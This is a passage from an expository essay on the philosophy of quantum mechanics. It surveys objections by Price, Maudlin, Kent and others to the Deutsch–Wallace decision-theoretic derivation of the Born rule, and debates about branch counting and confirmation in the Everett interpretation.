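Greaves does not think Deutsch and Wallace have proved that an agent should care about her successors in proportion to their Born weights. If the agent isn't uncertain about anything, measurement neutrality is no longer an obvious requirement, because two ways of carrying out the same measurement can give her different arrangements of successors. Greaves instead accepts the Born rule as more or less basic, partly because she can find no plausible alternative. She compares it to self-interest. If a person is only a series of suitably connected stages, perhaps nothing deeper explains why one stage should care about the later ones, but people still care about their futures.

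### Price: fairness between successors

The philosopher Huw Price, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), gives "two cheers" for the caring measure. He agrees with Greaves that uncertainty about which successor one will become is irrelevant. Suppose someone must make a choice that will affect several children, and he wants to maximise their total happiness. He then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could now weight each child's happiness by his confidence that he will be that child, but rationality requires only that he act on what matters to him when he chooses. Price thinks the same is true of an Everettian. But he also thinks that once she sees her successors as a group of real people, she may reasonably decide not to maximise a weighted sum of their benefits.

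To support this, Price imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it in place of the missing one. He could lose his other leg or die in the operation, but the risks are small, so it seems rational to agree. On the way to the clinic, he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, remove the copy's one good leg and attach it to Price. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, and when he complains, the staff will show him the consent form that "he" signed. Price is much less happy with this arrangement, even though he is certain to be the one who gets the leg. Being told that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

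Price explains this by considering why people usually give little thought to unlikely misfortunes. Before the ordinary operation, he ignores the possible patient who ends up with no legs because he is confident that patient will never exist. In the Everett interpretation, the patient certainly will exist. If a benefit on high-weight branches requires pain on a low-weight branch, someone really suffers that pain. Greaves suggests saying that there is "less of" a low-weight successor, though he is no less real. Price does not see why that should reduce anyone's concern for the successor, since a principle against deliberately harming people does not depend on how much of them there is.

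Price therefore suggests some alternative principles. An Everettian might refuse to knowingly let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. She might also play lotteries, since unequal good luck seems less objectionable than unequal bad luck. A two-dollar ticket with weight one in a million on a prize of a million dollars pays only one dollar on average, but she can be certain that one of her successors will be rich, at a trivial cost to the rest. Finally, Price suggests that she might accept fewer successors if they were better off, as in quantum Russian roulette, a thought experiment in which the agent dies on some branches and does well on the others. By his own argument, however, she can also care about the people who would lose her on the branches where she dies, which gives her a reason to refuse.

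Wallace replies that a suitable utility function captures much of what Price wants. Suppose a bet gives most successors a benefit of utility 1 but causes one successor suffering of utility −1,000. An agent who follows the Born rule accepts the bet if the weight of the suffering is less than 1/1,001. If she later judges the suffering to be worse, she can give it a utility of −1,000,000, and she will then accept only if its weight is below about one in a million. Making this change for ethical reasons is consistent with the theorem. Wallace himself doesn't feel inclined to make it, and he acknowledges that this may seem callous.

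Wallace says that she violates continuity if she instead refuses to risk the suffering at any weight, however small. She prefers the benefit to getting nothing, but prefers getting nothing to an act that gives the benefit with weight 1 − w and the suffering with weight w, for every w above zero. He adds that without continuity one could still extend the Born rule to her by counting the suffering as infinitely bad. Her policy would also be hard to follow, because nearly every act leads to some disaster on a branch of tiny weight. She would have to forbid every act or use the weights to choose between disasters.

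Wallace's reply therefore deals well with Price's concern about suffering. It does not deal with his concern about fairness. Price asks whether it is better to leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second bequest leaves nobody worse off and makes six children better off, but Price thinks that many people would call it worse because it is unjust. Now suppose that the seven heirs are successors of the agent on seven branches of equal weight. Let u be any utility function on which more money is better. The value of the unequal bequest is

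(6 × u($1,100) + u($1,000))/7,

which is always greater than u($1,000), the value of the equal one. Changing the utility function cannot make the equal bequest come out better, because her objection is to the differences between the branches and not to anything that happens on one of them.

This agent violates either diachronic consistency or state supervenience, rather than continuity. If each successor cares only about her own money, six of them prefer the unequal bequest and the seventh is indifferent, so diachronic consistency requires the original agent to prefer it too. If the successors share her sense of fairness, they will turn down the extra $100 and there is no conflict over time. But their preferences will then depend on what happens on other branches, and state supervenience, as Wallace states it, allows them to depend only on the state of the agent's own branch.

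Price concludes that the axioms restrict what an agent may care about, and that rationality cannot justify this restriction. The Everett interpretation adds the whole collection of branches to what exists, and she can have preferences about anything that exists. "Maximise the weighted sum" is itself a way of ranking whole collections of branches, so an agent who already ranks them in some other way has no reason to adopt it. He also notes that a crucial step of the Deutsch–Wallace argument relies on her caring about the total state, since it requires her to be indifferent between acts that produce the same total state.

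Greaves had considered a similar objection before Price, and she credits it to the philosopher Adam Elga. She answers that ordinary decision theory also forbids some consistent preferences. An agent may value prizes however she likes, but she may not rank gambles in any order she likes, and Greaves treats a collection of branches as a gamble, not a prize. Price thinks the comparison fails because only one outcome of an ordinary gamble ever exists. An Everettian who dislikes inequality between branches is concerned about real people, whereas a gambler who dislikes inequality between possible outcomes is concerned about people who, all but one, will never exist.

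According to Price, Greaves gave another answer at a 2007 conference, that all the recipients in the Everettian case are the agent herself. People often accept a loss at one time for a larger gain at another, although they would not impose the loss on somebody else. Price rejects this answer because decision theory does not distinguish recipients who are the agent from recipients who are not, but this seems too quick. The bequest looks unjust because the seventh child is a separate person with a complaint against the other six, and it is not obvious that one successor has this kind of complaint against another. Even if Greaves is right, though, the answer depends on a claim about personal identity and fairness, and an agent who rejects that claim has not made a mistake in reasoning.

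So Price's main point holds, although it does not show that following the Born rule is unreasonable. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael (2015), in *Essay Review*, observe that several critics accept the technical details of the proof but deny that its axioms are requirements of rationality. In their view, the axioms need not be requirements of rationality to make the Born rule a natural choice.

### Maudlin: having both lives

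The philosopher Tim Maudlin's agent thinks that branching gives her an opportunity nobody in a single world has, and she has no complaint about unfairness. Maudlin made the case in a 2014 critical study of Wallace's *The Emergent Multiverse* in *Noûs*. According to *Maudlin on Wallace on the Problem of Probability* (2015), a summary for a seminar at the London School of Economics, he objects to the set of rewards available to Wallace's agent. Each reward goes to one successor on one branch, so the set leaves out having two incompatible things at once, such as a life as a physicist on one branch and as a historian on another. Maudlin thinks that someone who takes the Everett interpretation seriously should be able to value having both.

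Wallace had already discussed a similar case, which Elga suggested at a seminar in 2004. A student likes both physics and history but prefers physics. Most of all, she would like to become a physicist in half of her branches and a historian in the other half. If physics has utility 1 and history 0.9, the mixture has an expected utility of 0.95, which is less than that of physics alone. No other choice of utilities would give the mixture the highest expected utility, because a weighted average can never be greater than the larger of the two values.

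Wallace poses a dilemma about the successor who ends up studying history. She prefers physics, and changing to it would not hurt her counterpart on the other branch. If she would change, she disagrees with the student who arranged the split, and diachronic consistency fails. If she would not, then history after the split must be worth more to her than physics against the result of the split, so it was a mistake to describe it simply as "history". Once she counts it as a different reward with a higher utility, she can follow the Born rule. Wallace compares her to an ordinary student who prefers physics to history but lets a coin decide, and for whom history after a coin toss is better than physics, perhaps because she finds it comforting to have someone or something else make the choice.

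The dilemma works against a student who merely enjoys leaving things to chance, since that enjoyment is part of her life whichever subject she gets. It is less effective against Maudlin's agent. Her successor who studies history has a good reason not to switch to physics, because then there would be two physicists and no historian. The historian and the original agent agree about this, so their preferences don't conflict over time. History is worth more to the historian because the physicist exists in another branch.

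One could still keep the expected-utility formula by describing her reward as "history while another successor studies physics", but this violates reward availability, one of the axioms from which Wallace derives the formula. The axiom requires that some act give all her successors that reward, and none can, because if they all studied history there would be no physicist. Wallace accepts that decision theory would be unworkable if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about, and replies that the same is true in a single world. But the student can have both lives only in the Everett interpretation.

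*Maudlin on Wallace on the Problem of Probability* raises a different doubt. Someone who kept paying for experiments of this kind would experience only one result each time, and might soon decide that she was wasting her money. A reader answers in a comment that she might want to be remembered as both a physicist and a historian, or to do as much good as possible across all the branches. This is a fair answer, since people often care about things they will never experience, such as how their children will live after the parents' own deaths. An agent who wanted to experience both lives herself would be disappointed, but she would have misunderstood what branching can give her.

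Wallace also reports a broader view that Maudlin defended in seminars. On this view, decision theory in a deterministic world requires only that preferences be transitive, so any transitive ranking of acts is acceptable under the Everett interpretation, which is deterministic. Wallace replies that even in a deterministic world, an agent's preferences must also be consistent over time, must not depend on how a state is described, and must be ones she could physically act on, at least approximately. These demands are reasonable, but the agent who wants both lives can meet them. She does not change her mind after branching, the two careers make a real difference to the total state, and she can get both with a single spin measurement.

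An Everettian can resist this by denying that other branches are something the agent gets. Wilson argues in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that the problem of making sense of uncertainty does not arise once one connects the theory to the metaphysics of possibility. If other branches are only alternative possibilities, a historian who takes satisfaction in the physicist in the other branch is like someone in a single world who takes satisfaction in a career she could have had. But an agent who accepts Wallace's picture, in which both successors are equally real, does not have this reason to give up her preference.

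## Counting branches and testing the theory: Dizadji-Bahmani and Kent

An agent who ignores the Born rule might give every branch equal weight. Suppose she has a ticket that pays r on up and nothing on down, and the measurement produces one branch of each kind. The ticket is then worth r/2 to her, whatever the amplitudes. Suppose also that the successor who wins will measure a second electron with no money at stake. There will then be three branches, and the ticket pays in two of them, so it is worth 2r/3. If r is 12 euros, the second measurement raises the ticket's value from 6 euros to 8.

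As with game C in Wallace's proof, branching indifference and diachronic consistency together require her not to care about the idle split. But she would pay almost 2 euros for a machine that splits the winner in two, and almost 6 for one that splits the winner a thousand ways. To defend paying, she must reject at least one of the two axioms. She could say that the winner should also welcome the split, because more people will then have 12 euros, but then she cares about the number of winners rather than the proportion.

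She can also lose money for certain. Suppose she keeps her eyes closed during both measurements. After the first, she is on one of two branches, so she will sell the ticket for 6 euros. After the second, she may be on any of three, so she will buy it back for 8, leaving her 2 euros poorer on every branch. Simon Saunders concludes in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) that this "naive" rule is not a coherent probability rule.

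### Is there a number of branches?

Wallace's more basic objection is that branches have no definite number. Decoherence separates them gradually, and their number depends on how finely one describes them. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, writes that a description with 100 branches can become one with 10,000 at a smaller scale, and that there is no sharp point at which this process ends. The ratio of branches with one outcome to branches with another need not stabilize either. One description might give equal numbers of branches for up and down, and a finer one might give a thousand times as many for up as for down. He concludes that there is "not even an approximate fact of the matter" about how many worlds exist.

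The philosopher Foad Dizadji-Bahmani replied to this argument in 2015, and again in a talk, *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*. He thinks Everettians have not justified calling the number of branches either indeterminate, meaning that no such number exists, or indeterminable, meaning that it exists but nobody can find it out. An indeterminable number would not help Wallace much, since people often act on estimates of things they cannot measure. An indeterminate one would help him more, but he would then have to explain how there can be many branches but no number of them.

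In *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wallace compares counting worlds to counting clouds. A cloudy sky clearly contains clouds, but nothing settles which wisps count as one cloud. He gives a lower limit of 10 to the power of 10²⁰ for the number of worlds, but no best estimate. The comparison explains how there can be many worlds but no particular number of them, and it seems enough to defend the claim that the number is indeterminate.

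Dizadji-Bahmani's other point is that the burden of proof is on Wallace, who needs to show that rationality requires branching indifference. Even if branches can't be counted, an agent can still violate the axiom in some other way, perhaps on a whim. Ruling out branch counting, the best-known rival, therefore doesn't show that indifference is rationally required.

Another way is outcome egalitarianism, which Price suggested. The agent treats the outcomes she distinguishes as equally important, however many branches realise each one, so she doesn't need to count branches. But her bets then depend on how she describes the outcomes. If a measurement has three possible results and she wins on two, she can treat the three results as the outcomes and value the bet at two-thirds of the prize, or treat winning and losing as the outcomes and value it at half.

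The physicist Adrian Kent makes a related suggestion in *One world versus many* (2009). His agent identifies her successors by their states of mind and divides her concern according to the splits they remember. In the ticket example, the loser gets half her concern and the two winners get a quarter each. The ticket is therefore worth 6 euros with or without the idle measurement, which avoids the problem with naive counting.

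She violates state supervenience instead. Wallace's game C has two results and game D has three, so she values C at half the prize and D at two-thirds, even though splitting and erasing can leave both games in the same final state. She must therefore say that the order of the splits matters even after every trace of it, including her successors' memories, is gone.

### Newer counting rules

In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a rule that counts branches when the agent observes the result. The agent's confidence in up should be 1/2 if she looks straight after the first measurement, and 2/3 if she keeps her eyes closed until the second is over. Since each measurement has only one moment of observation, she does not change her odds along the way, and nobody can exploit her by buying the ticket and selling it back.

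Khawaja's argument for the rule is that it makes beliefs as accurate as possible. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between an agent's degrees of belief and the truth. If her confidence in up is c, her inaccuracy is 2(1 − c)² on each of the two up branches and 2c² on the down branch. The total is

4(1 − c)² + 2c²,

which is smallest when c = 2/3. But this sum treats inaccuracy on every branch as equally important. If one multiplies each branch's inaccuracy by its weight, the total is smallest when c equals the Born probability. An agent therefore has to decide how much each branch matters before she can use accuracy to choose between counting and weighing.

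The rule also has the odd consequence that she should be willing to pay almost 2 euros for a blindfold that benefits none of her successors, because the 12-euro ticket is worth 6 euros if she looks at once and 8 if she waits. Khawaja proposes making the rule imprecise when the number of branches is vague. But if the ratios vary as much as Wallace thinks, an imprecise rule will often not determine what she should do.

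Saunders has tried to reconcile counting with the Born rule. In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022), he proposes a rule that follows Boltzmann's method of counting microstates in statistical mechanics and gives equal probabilities to branches of equal amplitude. An electron with weight 2/3 on up and 1/3 on down has two such branches for up and one for down, so the probability of up is 2/3. This matches the Born rule, but *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that Saunders's rule does not follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics. Someone who wants to count all branches equally has no reason to divide them into pieces of equal amplitude first, unless she already thinks amplitude matters.

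### Does more branching mean more value?

If every branch counts equally, branching seems to multiply the good and the bad. In his interview with Wallace, Wiblin asks whether he should therefore do a week of dull work before a week of parties, so that more versions of him enjoy the parties. Suppose the work is worth −1 and the parties +1 on each branch, and the number of branches doubles between the two weeks. Working first gives a total of −1 + 2 = 1, and partying first gives 1 − 2 = −1. If we instead multiply the value on each branch by the branch's weight, both orders give a total of 0, because the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

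Wallace replies that no individual successor gets more pleasure than before. He adds that the physics is equally compatible with a growing number of copies and with a fixed number of copies that become increasingly different from one another. He also argues that multiplying all utilities by the same factor changes no decision, just as measuring happiness in smaller units doesn't make anyone happier. The scaling argument doesn't settle Wiblin's question, because the factor is larger in the second week than in the first. Rejecting the advice to work first requires denying either that the number of branches is well defined or that it matters.

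Wallace can think of one case in which mere branching might affect a choice. Someone who wants there to be more happy people could try to cause extra branching, perhaps by turning on a neon light, as Wiblin suggests. Wallace again replies that, in practice, agents cannot influence how much branching occurs. He thinks a stable decision theory will have to ignore mere branching, but he accepts that others can challenge this. He cannot use the theorem to answer them, because branching indifference is one of its axioms.

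### Numbers in the sky

Branch weights are much better defined than branch numbers, but this may not be a reason to care about them. Kent devised several toy multiverses to separate the two questions. In one, advanced beings simulate a universe that contains conscious people and a machine with a red button and a paper tape. When someone presses the button, the beings delete the universe and create two successors. These differ only in the new digit on the tape, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and in a number that the beings write in an inaccessible part of the sky, which is p in the first and 1 − p in the second. People can see these numbers, which otherwise have no effect.

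If p is 0.9, someone who treats the numbers as weights will value a ticket that pays 10 euros on 0 at 9 euros. But there is only one universe of each kind, and the number above a successor's head is no reason to care nine times as much about him as about the other.

The numbers are no better as a guide to what people will see. After ten presses there are 1,024 universes, and only 56 of them have eight or more zeros in their history. Multiplying the numbers along each history gives those 56 universes 93% of the total weight. Someone who treats the weights as probabilities will therefore be confident of seeing at least eight zeros, but her successors in the other 968 universes will see fewer.

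An Everettian can answer that people in this multiverse can count universes, which nobody can do in quantum mechanics. Kent therefore adds a multiverse in which counting is impossible. The beings create an unknown number of successors for each result, and promise only that the numbers in those successors' skies will add up to a known total for each result. People would like to treat all the universes equally, but they can't. The only consistent rule they can follow is to use the totals as weights. Kent argues that this still gives them no reason to think the numbers measure importance.

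This supports Dizadji-Bahmani's point that a rule needs its own justification. It does not refute Wallace's argument about C and D, which depends on the physical connection between weights and final states, not on a lack of alternatives. Kent's example has no such connection, because his beings could change the numbers in the sky without changing anything else.

### Exact axioms and fuzzy branches

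Kent also accuses Wallace of a double standard. Wallace rejects branch counting because branches have no exact boundaries, but then weights have no exact values either, and the axiom of ordering requires the agent to rank all available acts. Suppose the weight of up is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, depending on how one defines the branches. A ticket that pays 10 euros on up is worth between 4.999 and 5.001 euros, so at a price of 5 euros nothing settles whether she should buy it. She can't always treat such cases as ties, because ordering makes indifference transitive. In a long series of acts, she might be unable to rank any act against the next, yet clearly prefer the first to the last.

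The double standard is less serious than it looks, because the two kinds of vagueness differ so much in size. Kent himself finds it plausible that the total weight of an outcome is only very slightly vague, whereas Wallace thinks the number of branches has not even an approximate value. But the theorem is about agents with exact preferences. To apply it to real ones, somebody would have to prove that agents who nearly satisfy the axioms must nearly follow the Born rule, and Kent doubts that "nearly" has a suitable definition for bare comparisons between acts. Slight differences in weight can also matter a great deal when the stakes are extreme. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers the value of an act by 100,000. (Ordinary decision theory has similar trouble with tiny probabilities of catastrophe.)

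Kent credits the physicist Wojciech Zurek with a further objection, that Wallace's argument is circular. Physicists identify branches by showing that quantities such as the density of matter follow classical laws with a probability close to 1, and they use the Born rule to calculate this probability. Wallace would then be assuming the rule to find the agents whose preferences he uses to derive it. Everettians can reply that the calculation needs weight only as a measure of how much two states differ. Unitary evolution never increases this difference, so leaving out a small component gives nearly the same final state, and nobody has to call the component improbable. This reply doesn't explain why a small component should be unimportant, given that it may contain whole people.

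### Betting advice as evidence

The theorem is about an agent who already believes the Everett interpretation. Albert mainly objects to starting from that belief. Physicists believe quantum mechanics because the frequencies they observe match the Born rule, and an interpretation has to explain those frequencies. Advice on how to bet if the interpretation is true doesn't explain them. According to the interpretation, some observers see frequencies that match the Born rule and others see quite different ones.

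Hilary Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold answer by starting with an agent who is undecided between several theories, including branching theories that assign different weights. Her preferences between bets obey axioms like Savage's. When she sees a result, she becomes more confident in the theories that gave it more weight. Suppose she thinks the weight of 0 is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/2. She then runs the experiment 100 times and gets 75 zeros. The weight of her sequence is (3/4)⁷⁵(1/4)²⁵ on the first hypothesis and (1/2)¹⁰⁰ on the second. The first is about 480,000 times the second, so she becomes almost certain that the weight is 3/4.

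Kent applies this method to a multiverse with no weights. People who see 75 zeros come to believe in a weight near 3/4, and those who see 20 zeros believe in one near 1/5. Each group calculates that branches like its own have almost all the weight and concludes that its theory has passed the test, although every such theory is false in this multiverse.

Misleading evidence can also occur in a single world, where a fair coin may land heads 99 times out of 100. Kent thinks a one-world theory can deal with this by predicting that the data cannot be greatly compressed, so that such a run would refute the claim that the coin is fair. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that this substitute for probability has conceptual problems, and that Kent's worries about many worlds also arise for one. They have a point, since no method of learning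 works after a sufficiently unlucky run. But the unlucky observers certainly exist in the Everett interpretation, whereas in a single world they probably never will. An Everettian can set them aside only by saying that they have little weight, and Kent asks why weight should matter.

He then compares two more multiverses. In one, the beings create three copies of the universe with a 0 for every universe with a 1. After many presses, almost everyone has seen zeros about three-quarters of the time. In the other, they create one universe of each kind but make every feeling in the 0 universe three times as intense. An agent might reasonably care three times as much about her successor there, which again gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4, but almost everyone sees zeros about half the time. How much to care about a successor and what to expect to see are therefore different questions. This is a particular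 problem for Greaves's caring measure, because her agent isn't uncertain about what she will see.

In 2014 the philosophers Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault posed a dilemma for the theorem. Jansson's Everley, who got + 900 times in 1,000 measurements with equal weights, illustrates it. If she obeys the theorem, she must keep betting at even odds, which conflicts with the usual practice of inferring chances from frequencies. If she lets the frequencies set her odds, she can learn the Born rule from experiments and the theorem is redundant.

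March rejects both halves of the dilemma. The theorem is about agents who accept the Everett interpretation and know the weights, so Everley can respond to her results by doubting the interpretation or the weights she assumed, as scientists normally do with surprising data. Learning the rule from experiments doesn't make the theorem useless either, since observed frequencies alone don't explain why weights should guide anyone's bets. It is still unclear, however, why 900 results of + should make her doubt an interpretation on which somebody was certain to see exactly that. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, draws a similar lesson from Dawid and Thébault, arguing that even if rational agents must bet according to weights, a further argument is needed to show that the weights are objective probabilities.

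In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no such argument can succeed. Everettians can't deduce the Born rule, because a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction until someone picks a marble at random, and nothing picks a branch. Everettians can't add the rule as a physical axiom either, because branches emerge from the quantum state and aren't basic to the theory. That would be like deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then decreeing that they are yellow. Everettians also can't infer the rule from past experiments. Such inferences assume that nature is uniform, but almost every pattern of results occurs on some branch, so Everettians would have to assume that they are on a suitable one.

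Their argument against deduction applies to the further step from preferences to physical probabilities, which evidence seems to require. It doesn't show a mistake in Wallace's proof, whose premises and conclusion are both about preferences.

Baxter defends the axiom. On this view, a probability concerns which record a future observer will have, not whether the record will exist. If a dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players, the ace of spades is certain to be dealt, but each player has a one-quarter chance of getting it. Collapse theories also postulate the Born rule, so Baxter sees no reason to demand that Everettians derive it. He adds that Adlam and Barandes tacitly count all sequences of records equally, which an Everettian who has postulated the Born rule will not do.

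Baxter acknowledges that the card players are different people before the deal, whereas the Everettian observer is one person with several futures. He thinks this makes probability harder to express in ordinary language but does not make it impossible. If he is right, observed frequencies can be evidence for quantum mechanics in the usual way, but they get this role from the postulate, not the Deutsch–Wallace theorem.
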